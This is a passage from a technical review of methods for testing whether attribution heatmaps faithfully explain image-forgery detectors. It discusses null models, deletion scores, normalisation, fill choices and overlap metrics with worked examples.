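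where s_i is the score of pixel i. For a nearly perfect model, it should be close to 100%. The same region counts in images without the artefact, because its absence there tells the model that the label is negative.

Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks with five kinds of artefact: a watermark, blur, added pixel noise and changes in brightness or hue. About 70 reached 95% accuracy. None of the five attribution methods they tested, which included plain gradients, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM, consistently put nearly all of its attribution on the artefact. SHAP, which estimates each feature's average contribution over many combinations of features, did best. When the artefact covered 40% of the image, SHAP put 69% of its attribution there on average, whereas random scores would have put 40% there.

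The methods did better with a watermark that was present than with one that was missing, so maps may be especially misleading when used to explain a verdict of "genuine". The methods were also no better at finding faint artefacts, which are the ones a person would most need help with. In a similar experiment with beer reviews, only the articles "a" and "the" revealed the label. The model was right more than 97% of the time, but the articles received 8.6% of the total attention weight, barely more than their 7.9% share of the words. This is another reason to be careful about using attention as an explanation, although the model was not a transformer.

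Zhou and colleagues advise developers to do a "dry run" of their method on such a model before using it on the real one. For a forgery detector, the planted feature should resemble the evidence the detector is supposed to find. A visible watermark is too easy to detect. A patch of the photograph that has passed through an image generator's autoencoder would be closer, with its position random and the labels assigned at random beforehand. If the retrained head cannot exceed 50% accuracy, the encoder does not pick up the trace, and the experiment cannot test the method. If the head succeeds but the map misses the patch, the method is unsuitable for this kind of evidence. If the map finds the patch, the result is encouraging but not conclusive, because real traces may be weaker or more spread out.

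### A dead salmon for comparison

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and ran the standard analysis of the time. The analysis found regions of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the researchers had deliberately not corrected for the thousands of comparisons involved. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses "dead salmon" for a similar result in machine learning, in which an analysis returns an explanation for a system known to contain no relevant mechanism. It proposes running the entire analysis on such systems and comparing the results with those from the system being studied.

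The comparison becomes a statistical test with a few definitions. Let T be a measure of how good an explanation is. For attribution maps, the paper suggests the correlation between the scores and the actual effects of changing the input. Compute T once for the trained model and once for each of B null models, such as randomised networks. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of null models with T at least as high as the trained model's) / (B + 1)

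With 20 null models, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. If one of the 20 does as well as the trained detector, p is 2/21, or about 0.095. The map's apparent quality is then not convincing evidence that the detector learned anything relevant.

The paper's own experiments used probes, small classifiers that predict a property from a network's internal values. Probes on every layer of the language model BERT predicted the sentiment of film reviews much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. The words carry information about sentiment, and a random network preserves enough of it for a probe to use. Similarly, an attribution map may beat random scores because of the photograph and the architecture rather than training.

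The choice of null model determines what the comparison can show. For a detector with a fixed encoder and a trained head, at least three are available:

| Null model | What it tells us if its maps do as well as the detector's |
|---|---|
| Whole network random | The photograph and the architecture are enough to produce the result |
| Trained encoder, random head | Training on forgeries added nothing to the result |
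| Trained encoder, head trained on shuffled labels | The link between images and labels added nothing |

None of these is expensive, because the encoder's weights stay fixed in the last two and training a small head is quick. The third has a useful peculiarity. A small head probably can't memorise more than 100,000 random labels. The best it can do is return the overall share of fakes for every image. In the Kuturin data this share is 9%, which corresponds to a logit of

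ln(0.09 / 0.91) ≈ −2.3

whatever the photograph shows. This departs from the second test of Adebayo and colleagues, which requires memorisation, but it gives the developer a nearly unresponsive detector with the same encoder as the real one. The correct map for it is almost blank. If the display software produces a confident red patch over the eggs for this detector, a similar patch from the real detector is weak evidence.

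### Passing the test with an unresponsive detector

All of these tests evaluate a method on a model, so they don't establish that the detector responded to the photograph in dispute. Even for an unresponsive detector, such as detector A in the table of invented logits, the gradient map may change completely when the weights become random, because the tiny slopes of the trained and random networks have unrelated patterns. The method then passes the test, although the map of the eggs still shows only fluctuations. For this kind of reason, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls the randomisation tests necessary but not sufficient.

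A correct map can even fail. Suppose the trained detector and its randomised copy are both completely unresponsive, and a good method gives a blank map for each. All the means, variances and covariances in the SSIM formula are then zero, which leaves

SSIM = (C₁ / C₁) · (C₂ / C₂) = 1

This is the score for identical maps, so the test would reject the method even though both maps are correct. Rank correlation is undefined for the same pair. Randomisation tests are therefore meaningful only on photographs where the paired check found a clear response.

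Passing this test also does not show that a method can withstand tampering with the input. Kitłowski, Wiącek and Modrzejewski report in *The Perceived Fragility of Explanations in Audio Models* that inaudible changes to a recording can distort the heatmaps of audio deepfake detectors without changing the predicted label.

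## Testing a map by deleting what it highlights

A method that depends on the trained model can still give a poor map of a particular photograph. A more direct test is to delete what the map highlights, usually by blurring it, and measure how far the detector's score falls. Kuturin and colleagues use this as their main test of whether a map explains anything.

### Measuring the fall in score

Blurring only the reddest patch would test only the top of the map's ranking. The usual deletion test works through the whole ranking. It deletes the highest-ranked region and records the fall in the logit, then deletes the next region as well, and continues until nothing is left. The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) is the average of these falls:

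AOPC = (1/N) · Σ_(i = 1 to N) [f(x) − f(x_i)]

Here f(x) is the logit of the photograph, N is the number of regions, and x_i is the photograph without its i highest-ranked regions.

Suppose a detector gives the egg photograph a logit of 2, and four regions contribute additively: 2.4 from the eggs, 0.8 from the tray, 0.6 from the tabletop and 0.2 from the wall. Blurring all four lowers the logit to −2. The table shows the total fall in the logit after each step.

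| Order of deletion | 1 region | 2 regions | 3 regions | 4 regions | AOPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eggs, tray, tabletop, wall | 2.4 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 3.35 |
| Wall, tabletop, tray, eggs | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 4.0 | 1.65 |
| Average over all possible orders | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 2.50 |

Even the worst possible order scores 1.65, because every order ends with the same blurred photograph. An AOPC therefore means little until we compare it with the score of a random order. Here the best map scores 0.85 higher than a random order.

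How much a map can outperform a random deletion order depends on how the detector's response is spread over the image. If each region contributed exactly 1 unit, every order would score 2.5, and even a perfect map could not beat a random one. This matters for forgery detectors because many respond to traces that cover the whole frame. A map that fails to beat random may be wrong, or it may correctly show that no region matters more to the detector than another.

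Kuturin and colleagues delete by blurring the top 15%, 30%, 45%, 60%, 80% and then 100% of the ranking. They normalise the scores using the logits of the original and the completely blurred photograph, which presumably means that each fall counts as a share of the total fall. On that scale, the best order in the example scores 0.84 and a random order scores 0.63, an advantage of 0.21.

### Controls that never consult the detector

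A trivial control is a map made without running the detector. The study uses three: random noise, a soft blob at the centre of the frame, and the edges in the photograph. If a method can't beat these, there is no evidence that its map contains information about the detector.

The researchers compare each map with the random map on the same photograph:

advantage for photograph j = AOPC_j(map) − AOPC_j(random map)

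Some photographs lose most of their score after any deletion and others hardly change, and pairing removes much of this variation. The researchers average the advantages and estimate the uncertainty by bootstrapping. They draw a sample of the same size from their data, with replacement, and recompute the average, repeating this 2,000 times. The middle 95% of these averages forms the interval, and a method passes if the whole interval lies above zero.

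In the main run on the selected detector, the researchers resampled single photographs instead of whole scenes, so the intervals for that run are probably somewhat too narrow.

Another limitation of the random control is that its scattered ranking blurs many isolated squares, whereas a heatmap with smooth blobs blurs a few solid areas. A detector might react differently to the two. The centre blob is a partial safeguard because it also blurs a solid area, and it did not do significantly better than noise.

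### One test on two detectors

The table gives the average advantage over random for the most familiar methods and the two other controls, with 95% intervals. The number of images is in brackets. Raw attention uses only the attention table of the encoder's last layer.

| Map | First-fix detector, edits (100) | Selected detector, edits (200) | Selected detector, generated images (60) |
|---|---|---|---|
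| RISE | −0.06 [−0.47, 0.32] | +0.177 [0.148, 0.208] | +0.106 [0.071, 0.148] |
| Occlusion | −0.18 [−0.57, 0.23] | +0.176 [0.139, 0.220] | +0.113 [0.062, 0.155] |
| Attention rollout | +0.24 [−0.04, 0.56] | +0.159 [0.126, 0.197] | +0.078 [0.056, 0.100] |
| SmoothGrad | −0.10 [−0.36, 0.16] | +0.128 [0.093, 0.176] | +0.069 [0.045, 0.096] |
| Integrated gradients | −0.06 [−0.27, 0.13] | +0.119 [0.088, 0.158] | +0.069 [0.048, 0.092] |
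| Raw attention | +0.07 [−0.21, 0.32] | +0.065 [0.032, 0.103] | −0.032 [−0.073, 0.004] |
| Grad-CAM | −0.17 [−0.59, 0.13] | +0.006 [−0.034, 0.053] | −0.042 [−0.077, −0.011] |
| Centre blob | +0.03 [−0.50, 0.55] | +0.037 [−0.055, 0.098] | −0.058 [−0.120, −0.002] |
| Edges | +0.22 [−0.08, 0.61] | +0.015 [−0.009, 0.040] | −0.037 [−0.085, 0.005] |
| All maps that beat random | 0 of 13 | 12 of 17 | 8 of 17 |

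Two of the seventeen maps are the centre and edge controls, so twelve of the fifteen real methods passed on edited photographs. Grad-CAM and two relatives, Grad-CAM++ and LayerCAM, failed, and none of the three showed an advantage on generated images either. This is awkward for moderation software, since Grad-CAM is fast and vendors recommend it.

Six of the fifteen are the researchers' own. The best of these, the region ensemble, combines three maps and aligns the result with superpixels (small groups of similar neighbouring pixels). It passed both tests, scoring +0.155 on edits and +0.059 on generated images, but did not have the highest score on either.

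Deleting the centre of generated images changed the detector's logit less than deleting random patches did. A heatmap that highlights the centre of a wholly generated product photograph may therefore look natural but show what affects the detector less accurately than a random heatmap would.

### Whether the ranking belongs to the detector

Kuturin and colleagues conclude that a ranking of attribution methods is "a property of the detector", because the maps and the protocol stayed the same while the detector changed. They say that on the first-fix detector, the test was measuring maps of a nearly constant negative logit.

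The first run used 100 edited photographs and the second used 200. The first also covered only thirteen of the seventeen maps. The researchers tested three of the missing four, all based on superpixels, in a separate run on all 368 edits, and none beat random. The fourth missing map shows how far each patch's token departs from the average.

A much bigger difficulty is the width of the first run's intervals. Doubling a sample should narrow an interval by a factor of about 1.4, but for edits, the first-fix detector's intervals are 6 to 15 times as wide as the selected detector's. Both runs used 60 generated images, and the first-fix intervals for those are still about 4 to 12 times as wide.

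Because of this, the test could easily have missed a real advantage on the first-fix detector. For all thirteen maps, the interval from the first run includes the advantage measured in the second. Occlusion's interval, for example, runs from −0.57 to 0.23, which includes the second run's 0.176. Attention rollout is the clearest case because it produces the same map for both detectors, yet its estimated advantage was higher on the first-fix detector, where it failed, than on the selected one, where it passed. The comparison therefore shows that the maps beat random on the selected detector, but not that they did worse on the first-fix detector.

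The normalisation may explain the wide intervals. If each fall is a share of the total, the normalised fall is

[f(x) − f(x_i)] / [f(x) − f(x_blurred)]

Suppose two maps produce average falls that differ by 0.05 logit units. The normalised difference is about 0.01 if blurring the whole photograph lowers its logit by 4, but 5 if blurring lowers it by only 0.01. Small fluctuations could therefore produce large scores on an unresponsive detector. If the blurred copy has the higher logit, the total change is negative, and a map that highlights evidence of forgery gets a negative score. The protocol flags photographs whose total change is too small, so how much these problems distort the results depends on the cutoff.

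This explanation is an inference, but the published numbers support it. If the logit fell steadily from the original to the blurred copy, no normalised advantage could exceed 1. Yet in another run on the first-fix detector, with 120 photographs, one map had an average advantage of 2.36. In a comparison of two maps from that run, the average difference was 1.36, and a single photograph contributed two thirds of the total. Its own difference must have been about

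1.36 × 120 × 2/3 ≈ 109

If a detector's output is nearly constant, a difference of 109 is quite possible as a multiple of the tiny total change, but it would be very strange in logit units.

Small totals may not fully explain the wide intervals. The first-fix detector fires on the generated images in its benchmark, so its logit varies there, but those intervals are wide too. Perhaps blurring changes its score erratically because it learned to respond to file encoding.

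The safer conclusion is that the detector determines whether the test can measure a ranking. To show that the ranking itself changes, one would run both detectors on the same photographs and compute, for each photograph, the difference between a map's advantage with one detector and its advantage with the other, using resampled scenes to get an interval. Reporting the unnormalised falls beside the normalised ones would show whether normalisation had inflated the results. Even then, the evidence would come from two detectors with the same architecture in one preprint.

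### Evidence from other models

Independent experiments suggest that the ranking of attribution methods depends on the model. *EvalAttAI* (Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) tested six methods on three networks that sort small photographs into ten categories. The networks were an ordinary one, one trained on noisy images to make it more robust, and a Bayesian one, which represents uncertainty about its parameters. The researchers replaced the highest-ranked pixels, up to 45% of each image, with the average colour and measured how fast accuracy fell on 5,000 images. The table shows each method's rank in this deletion test.

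| Method | Ordinary network | Trained on noise | Bayesian network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| SmoothGrad | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Gradient times input | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Guided backpropagation | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Plain gradient | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| Grad-CAM | 6 | 5 | 6 |

The rank correlations between the columns are only 0.60, 0.49 and 0.31. The plain gradient is last on one network and second on another.

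The order of the methods depended even more on the test. Nielsen and colleagues also ran an insertion test, which starts with an empty image and restores the highest-ranked pixels first. On the ordinary network, Grad-CAM was significantly worse than random in the deletion test but was the only method significantly better than random in the insertion test. They applied Grad-CAM to the first layer of filters instead of the usual last layer, so its results may not be typical. The contradiction between the tests is harder to dismiss because it affects the other methods too. Integrated gradients came first or second in every deletion test and fifth or sixth in every insertion test.

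They propose a different test, which repeatedly adds a faint copy of the map to the image, rather than removing anything, and measures how quickly accuracy falls. This makes the ranking of methods more consistent, and identical for the noise-trained and Bayesian networks, with the plain gradient and SmoothGrad always in the top two places. But this test is biased towards the gradient, which has a natural advantage when the test adds tiny changes because it gives the direction in which such changes move the output fastest.

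Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, explain why AOPC scores from different models are hard to compare. They construct two models that each add up four inputs, all equal to 1, with these weights:

- model 1: 0.2, 0.3, 0.1, 0.4
- model 2: 0.0, 0.1, 0.7, 0.2

Both models output 1, and the weights of each are its perfect attribution map. This map has an AOPC of 0.75 for model 1 and 0.90 for model 2. A random order would average 0.625 for either model, so the perfect map beats it by 0.125 for model 1 and 0.275 for model 2. The map for model 2 scores higher only because that model relies on fewer inputs.

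Dividing by the total change can't correct this, because the total is 1 for both models. The remedy proposed by Edin and colleagues uses the lowest and highest AOPC that any order could achieve for the given model and input:

NAOPC = (AOPC − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

In the egg example the limits are 1.65 and 3.35, so a random order gets 0.5 on average and the best order gets 1.

They applied this to twelve language models. On one set of short reviews, the highest achievable AOPC averaged about 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 could be very good for the first and poor for the second. Normalisation often changed which models appeared to have the most faithful explanations, but it hardly changed the order of methods within a model, where the rank correlation between the old and new scores was 0.81 to 0.99. Comparing maps on the selected detector is therefore sounder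 than comparing the size of an advantage across the two detectors.

Differences between models remained after normalisation. The best method scored 0.75 on one model and 0.44 on another that had learned the same task. Edin and colleagues suspect that the methods' simplifying assumptions fit some models better than others, but they did not test this. These differences are probably the best independent support for the claim that faithfulness depends on the model, although the study concerns text.

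However, their normalisation would not solve the problem with the first-fix comparison. If the logit barely changes, the highest and lowest AOPC are nearly equal, so the formula again divides by a number close to zero. The method would also take a lot of computation for images. Its approximate search needs about B · N² runs of the model for an image divided into N regions, where B is the number of orders it keeps under consideration. With B = 5, a grid of 24 by 24 patches needs 1.7 million runs per photograph. Using 48 superpixels reduces this to 11,520, which is feasible for a small sample.

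Other work gives only indirect support. In *A comparative analysis of explainable AI (XAI) techniques*, Chakraborty, Dipto and colleagues (2026) report that Grad-CAM was robust and stable on VGG16 but inconsistent on a much shallower network. Bansal and colleagues found that gradient maps changed far less under added noise when the classifier had been trained to resist small changes to its input. A stable map is not necessarily faithful, since a map that always highlights a blob in the centre of the image is perfectly stable.

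Skliarov and colleagues (2025), whom Kuturin and colleagues cite, ran a strict version of the test on ordinary object classifiers. Several attribution methods beat a random baseline, even after correction for multiple comparisons. A general failure of attribution methods therefore probably does not explain the first-fix result. But none of this work varied whether a forgery detector responds to its input, so that part of the argument still rests on the Kuturin study.

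### What replaces the deleted region

To delete part of a photograph, software has to replace it with something else, and the detector may react to the replacement. A blurred square in an otherwise sharp image, for example, is unlike almost anything in the training data. The problem is worse for a forgery detector because blurring removes fine sensor noise, and so does the autoencoder in many editing tools. Blurring a genuine area could therefore make it look more artificial to the detector and raise the logit.

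In 2019, Hooker and colleagues proposed one remedy, called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). It deletes the highest-ranked pixels from the training and test images and trains a new model on what remains. The new model has seen such gaps in training, so a large fall in accuracy suggests that the deleted pixels carried information. Nielsen and colleagues object that the test then evaluates the maps on a different model from the one they explain. Also, if the trace of generation covers the whole frame, a retrained detector could find it in whatever remains, and every map would appear to fail.

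ROAD, a later method by Rong and colleagues (2022), keeps the original model. It estimates each missing pixel from its neighbours and adds a little noise, which makes the gap less conspicuous. This seems well suited to object recognition. For forgery detection, it has some of the same weakness as blurring, because it also replaces the fine detail that the detector may depend on.

Filling the gap with an image generator would look natural, but Kuturin and colleagues rule it out because the generator would add the trace that the detector looks for. When the unedited photograph is available, a better option is to replace each region with the original pixels, so that deleting the broken eggs restores the intact ones. The study has the unedited photograph for every edit, but the deletion scores it reports use only blur and average colour. In a real dispute only the customer has the original, so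 this version of the test is suitable for validating a method in advance.

The choice of filling can change the results. Kuturin and colleagues repeated the deletion test on the first-fix detector using the average colour instead of blur. The table gives the advantage over random.

| Map | Average colour | 95% interval for average colour | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edges | −0.66 | −2.89 to 0.74 | +0.20 |
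| Centre blob | +1.41 | −0.25 to 3.85 | −0.76 |
| Compact region | +0.78 | −0.30 to 2.27 | −1.06 |
| Region ensemble | +1.80 | −0.46 to 5.42 | −0.84 |
| Object regions | +2.36 | −0.15 to 6.56 | −0.76 |

The blur run covered all 368 edits and the colour run only 120, but the blur scores were also negative on those 120. The researchers take the reversal for their region methods as a warning that a ranking depends on the protocol. The warning is reasonable, but the evidence for it is weaker than the change of sign suggests. Every interval includes zero under both fillings. The centre blob reversed in the same way, so the cause isn't specific to region methods. Object regions had the highest average under the colour filling, but a few extreme values made that average positive. The median advantage was −0.077, and the method beat random on only 53 of the 120 photographs.

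More seriously, the researchers did not repeat this control on the selected detector, where the maps did pass, so all twelve successes on edited photographs come from tests that used blur. Occlusion also works by blurring patches, so its test partly repeats the measurement that produced the map. This overlap could explain why occlusion ranks above SmoothGrad and attention rollout, but not why those two passed, since they use no blurring. Kuturin and colleagues say that a map should pass under more than one kind of replacement, and none has yet done so.

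### Many comparisons, and unreliable scores

Testing many maps makes some false successes likely. On the first-fix detector, the researchers made 26 comparisons with a random baseline, 13 on edits and 13 on generated images. Two intervals excluded zero, both on generated images. If no map had a real advantage, about 1.3 of the 26 intervals would exclude zero by chance, so these two results are very weak evidence of one.

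Chance can't explain the results on the selected detector. If there were no real advantages, fewer than one of the 34 intervals should lie entirely above zero, but twenty did. The Bonferroni correction, a strict method that divides the permitted error rate by the number of comparisons, would make each interval about 62% wider if the averages are roughly normally distributed. By this rough calculation, all twenty would still lie above zero, though the weakest only just.

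Resampling by scene might widen the intervals for edits further. It widened the study's intervals for localisation scores by up to 64%. If the intervals for edits widened by that much on top of the Bonferroni correction, seven of the twelve successes on edits would remain: RISE, occlusion, attention rollout, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and two of the region methods. This assumption is deliberately pessimistic, since most of the localisation intervals widened by less. The main result is therefore fairly robust to statistical objections, but more open to doubts about what the deletion score measures.

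Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2020) examined the reliability of such scores in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*. Because there is no known correct map to check the scores against, they tested whether the scores were consistent with each other. One of their criteria adapts inter-rater reliability, a measure of agreement between judges used in psychology. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) explains that each image acts as a judge that ranks the attribution methods, and a reliable metric should give a similar ranking on every image. It also describes inter-method reliability, the extent to which images that score high with one method also score high with another.

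Tomsett and colleagues found the existing metrics unreliable for the model they studied. They could not identify the cause, because the model, the attribution method and the metric all affect the score. They advise using several metrics and investigating disagreements. The object-region result on the first-fix detector is an example of poor agreement between images. Its average was large and positive, but it was worse than random on more than half the photographs.

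Integrated gradients beat random in the deletion test on the selected detector but did poorly on infidelity, which Kuturin and colleagues measured in a separate run on 184 images. Infidelity is the gap between the change in score that a map predicts for a perturbation and the change that occurs, so lower is better. Integrated gradients scored 3.31, against about 1.1 to 1.2 for controls that ignore the image. The second metric is useful because deletion uses only the order of the scores in a map, whereas infidelity also depends on their relative sizes. The map may therefore rank regions usefully but poorly reflect how much each one matters, in which case a colour scale would mislead even if the reddest area were right.

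### Why attention rollout does so well

Attention rollout came third on both edited and generated images, although it never uses the trained head. This seems to conflict with the test's purpose, which is to measure whether a map explains the detector.

The likely explanation is that the encoder determines much of which regions can affect the score. Let e be the encoder's summary of the photograph and g the head that turns it into a logit. If blurring patch k changes the summary by Δe_k, then for small changes

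change in logit ≈ ∇g(e) · Δe_k

where ∇g(e) is the slope of the logit with respect to each number in the summary. The size of this change cannot exceed the length of ∇g(e) multiplied by the length of Δe_k. The slope is the same for every patch, so a patch that barely changes the summary can barely change the logit, whatever the head has learned. (The 44 pixel statistics bypass the encoder, but the selected detector hardly uses them.) Rollout estimates how much of each patch reaches the summary. If the estimate is roughly right, it identifies patches with a large potential effect for almost any head.

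The normalisation may also help rollout. Every deletion sequence ends with the fully blurred photograph. If a map ranks the most influential patches highest, deleting them first moves the summary quickly towards that of the blurred photograph, and the logit will tend to follow. The normalised score measures progress towards the final logit, so a map could score well without distinguishing evidence for forgery from evidence against it.

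This account is an inference, but the other results fit it. The centre and edge controls did not beat random, so a preference for central or detailed areas is not enough to explain the result. Raw attention, which also ignores the head, did much worse than rollout and failed on generated images, so following the information through all the layers seems to matter.

This result makes passing the deletion test weaker evidence. A map that beats random noise contains information about which regions influence the detector, but that information may come entirely from the ready-made encoder. RISE and occlusion led rollout by less than 0.02 on edits and by about 0.03 on generated images. To show that a map reflects what the detector learned about forgery, a developer needs a stronger control than noise. One candidate is rollout. Another is a map made by applying the same attribution method to a detector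 with the same encoder but a head trained on shuffled labels. The developer would run the deletion test on the real detector with both detectors' maps and require a clear paired advantage for the real detector's own map.

Running rollout's deletion test on the detector with the shuffled-label head would also be informative, provided that detector's logit varies enough to measure. If rollout beats random deletion there too, its success on the selected detector has little to do with forgery.

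### Testing the map of one photograph

An average over 200 photographs does not establish that the map in a particular dispute is right. Bansal and colleagues found that changing a setting such as the blur radius can alter individual maps greatly without the change showing in average scores over a dataset. The deletion test needs only about a hundred more runs of the detector, so it is practical to run on the disputed photograph itself.

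The software can blur the highlighted area and record how far the logit falls, then repeat this with an area of the same size and shape at 99 random positions. Keeping the shape avoids comparing a solid blob with scattered squares. If blurring the highlighted eggs lowers the logit by 2.3, and none of the other 99 positions lowers it by more than 0.9, the highlighted area has an unusual influence on the logit. If 30 of the positions lower it by more than 2.3, the highlighted area's influence is not unusual. When the highlight covers most of the frame, there is nowhere to move it, and the test can't support a claim about location.

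If an occlusion map was made by blurring, this test needs a different fill for the deleted area, and average colour is an easy choice. The red area is red because blurring it lowered the logit, so blurring it again would almost guarantee a pass. If the red area stands out under blur but not under average colour, its apparent importance may come from the detector's reaction to blurring.

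## Testing whether a map lands on the edit

A map that passes the deletion test marks a region that affects the detector's score. The moderator in a refund dispute cares more about where the customer altered the photograph, and a red patch over the broken eggs seems to show that. The patch is persuasive partly because the dispute is about the eggs, so the moderator already suspects that area.

Researchers sometimes reason in the same way. *An Explainable FFT-Based Spatial-Frequency Fusion Framework for Deepfake Detection* (2026) uses Grad-CAM and LIME to check whether a detector has learned shortcuts such as compression, and treats it as reassuring that both highlight facial areas. But its LIME analysis divides only the face into regions, so it could hardly have highlighted anything else. In *Why Fake?*, Vanian, Doumanoglou and Zarpalas say that explanations commonly highlight the entire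 face instead of specific artefacts.

A percentage can also mislead. *A Hybrid Deep Learning and Forensic Approach for Robust Deepfake Detection* (2025) reports that for 82% of correctly classified fakes, at least one of two maps, Grad-CAM or forensic, overlapped meaningfully with the manipulated region. Two independent maps that each succeeded 58% of the time would reach the same figure, since 1 − 0.42² = 0.82. A map that only highlighted the centre of a cropped face might also reach it.

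A map's overlap with the edit does not establish that the map shows what influenced the detector's score. A centred blob can cover the edit even though it is drawn without using the detector. Nebioglu and colleagues found detectors driven by the background, and a faithful map of one of these would lie mostly outside the edit.

### Three measures of overlap

Kuturin and colleagues compare each map with a reference mask, which marks the region the editing tool had instructions to change. Suppose a photograph has ten patches, two of them edited. A map gives the edited patches scores of 6 and 3, and the others 5, 4, 2 and five zeros. The three measures are:

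- **Pixel average precision (pixel AP)** ranks all pixels by score. At each edited pixel, it takes the share of pixels ranked so far that are edited, and then it averages these shares. With patches in place of pixels, this gives (1/1 + 2/4) / 2 = 0.75.
- **Relevance mass** is the share of the map's positive scores that lies inside the mask, here (6 + 3) / (6 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 2) = 0.45.
- **The pointing game** counts a hit if the map's highest score lies inside the mask. This map is a hit, and 13 hits in 20 photographs would give 13 / 20 = 0.65.

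A map of random scores should score roughly the edited share of the area on all three measures. In the main run on the selected detector, the random map scored 0.170, 0.168 and, for pointing, only 0.075. The low pointing score may come from the software's use of a fixed seed to generate the noise. If every photograph gets the same noise, the peak is always in the same place, and few edits cover it.

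Pixel AP depends only on the order of the scores, so a map can get a high pixel AP even if it badly misstates how much each region matters. Relevance mass depends on the sizes of the scores, but a display setting can change it. Kuturin and colleagues would apply a display filter to their chosen map. The filter added no evidence, but it raised the map's relevance mass from 0.278 to 0.476 and lowered its pixel AP from 0.486 to 0.434.

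### A centred blob ties with the best map

The table shows results for 200 edited photographs on the selected detector. It leaves out RISE because only five of its maps had any positive scores. The region ensemble, object regions and pooling decomposition are the researchers' own methods.

| Map | Pixel AP | Relevance mass | Pointing game | Beat random in the deletion test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
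| Region ensemble | 0.466 | 0.226 | 0.440 | yes |
| Centre blob | 0.462 | 0.216 | 0.560 | no |
| Object regions | 0.424 | 0.266 | 0.445 | yes |
| Raw attention | 0.387 | 0.280 | 0.475 | yes |
| Edges | 0.380 | 0.252 | 0.650 | no |
| Attention rollout | 0.360 | 0.195 | 0.420 | yes |
| Occlusion | 0.256 | 0.287 | 0.605 | yes |
| Integrated gradients | 0.180 | 0.207 | 0.170 | yes |
| Random | 0.170 | 0.168 | 0.075 | – |
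| Pooling decomposition | 0.138 | 0.179 | 0.240 | yes |
| Grad-CAM | 0.112 | 0.084 | 0.098 | no |

The region ensemble and the centre blob have similar pixel AP, with 95% intervals of 0.425 to 0.506 and 0.420 to 0.504. The edge map scores highest in the pointing game, probably because the sharpest detail in these photographs is often on the inserted or repainted object. A high overlap score is therefore no evidence that a map reflects the detector, since the centre blob and the edge map both ignore the detector and are among the best.

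Even the tie depends on correcting where the maps were placed. The researchers' software at first stretched them over the whole frame instead of the central square that the detector receives. In a run on the first-fix detector, placing the maps correctly raised the region ensemble's pixel AP from 0.398 to 0.489, while the centre blob's hardly changed, from 0.497 to 0.491.

For the fourteen real methods other than RISE, the rank correlation between the deletion result and each overlap measure is between 0.65 and 0.75. Methods that find influential regions also tend to land on the edit, but there are large exceptions. Kuturin and colleagues therefore go a little too far when they conclude that the deletion results follow none of the orderings by overlap.

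Occlusion is one exception. It passes the deletion test easily and has the highest relevance mass, yet its pixel AP is only 0.256. One possible reason is that pixel AP is higher for maps that cover the whole edit. Suppose an edit fills 10 of 100 patches but the detector responds to only two of them. A map that ranks those two first and scatters the other eight at random gets a pixel AP of about 0.34, even though it has found both patches the detector responds to. The smooth blobs of the region ensemble and the centre control have an advantage in pixel AP because a blob that hits part of an object usually covers most of it.

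### Large edits are nearly always central

Much of the centre blob's success comes from large edits, which have little room to miss the centre. In a square frame, a square edit that covers at least a quarter of the area must include the midpoint. If the edit covers only 4% of the area, its side is 0.2 of the frame's, and a randomly placed edit has a (0.2 / 0.8)², or about 6%, chance of including the midpoint.

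The measurements fit this. Kuturin and colleagues compared the pixel AP of the region ensemble with that of the centre blob on all 368 edits, using the first-fix detector. A positive difference means the ensemble had the higher pixel AP.

| Share of the frame edited | Scenes | Difference in pixel AP | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 1% | 4 | −0.025 | −0.074 to 0.011 |
| over 1%, up to 5% | 71 | +0.098 | 0.026 to 0.169 |
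| over 5%, up to 15% | 113 | −0.031 | −0.087 to 0.028 |
| over 15%, up to 35% | 80 | −0.072 | −0.125 to −0.023 |
| over 35% | 16 | −0.160 | −0.238 to −0.093 |

The selected detector shows the same pattern at the two ends of the range. On the 58 photographs with edits between 1% and 5%, the ensemble scored 0.336 and the blob 0.290. On the eight with edits over 35%, the ensemble scored 0.743 and the blob 0.925. An average over all sizes therefore depends heavily on how many large edits the test set contains. The ensemble scored higher on the smaller edits, which are the ones most like a small stain on a plush toy.

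### Good overlap on a detector that misses the edit

Maps of the first-fix detector land on the edit about as often as maps of the selected detector, even though the first-fix detector misses almost all of these edits. Kuturin and colleagues ran the same implementation of the region ensemble on both detectors and all 368 masks. Its pixel AP was 0.471 on the first-fix detector and 0.486 on the selected one, with intervals that overlap almost completely. If a map's overlap with the edit reflected the detector's evidence, the first-fix detector's AP should have been much lower.

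One of the ensemble's three components doesn't use the trained head, and the ensemble aligns its result with superpixels, which tend to follow the outlines of objects. Much of its overlap with the edit could therefore come from the photograph and the ready-made encoder. Kuturin and colleagues themselves offer the map "as a localiser, not an explanation".

### Which photographs the average includes

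Researchers also have to decide how to score the edits that the detector misses. Kuturin and colleagues report the scores in two ways. Conditional scoring averages over all valid maps with a positive score somewhere, whether or not the detector caught the edit. End-to-end scoring covers every edited photograph and gives a zero if the map is invalid, if it has no positive score or if the detector missed the edit.

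The selected detector caught 75 of the 200 edits in this run. All the maps in the next table were valid, so only missed edits scored zero, and dividing the overall average by the fraction of edits caught gives the average for caught edits. For the region ensemble, this is 0.200 × 200 / 75 = 0.53.

| Map | Conditional | End-to-end | Caught edits only | Missed edits only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region ensemble | 0.466 | 0.200 | 0.53 | 0.43 |
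| Centre blob | 0.462 | 0.175 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Random | 0.170 | 0.060 | 0.16 | 0.18 |

The conditional score of 0.466 is the right one for comparing attribution methods on the same detector, because misses do not affect it. The end-to-end score of 0.200 measures how well the detector and the map together would perform for a platform, averaged over all the edited photographs customers send. A moderator who sees only flagged photographs would need the average for caught edits, which the paper does not report.

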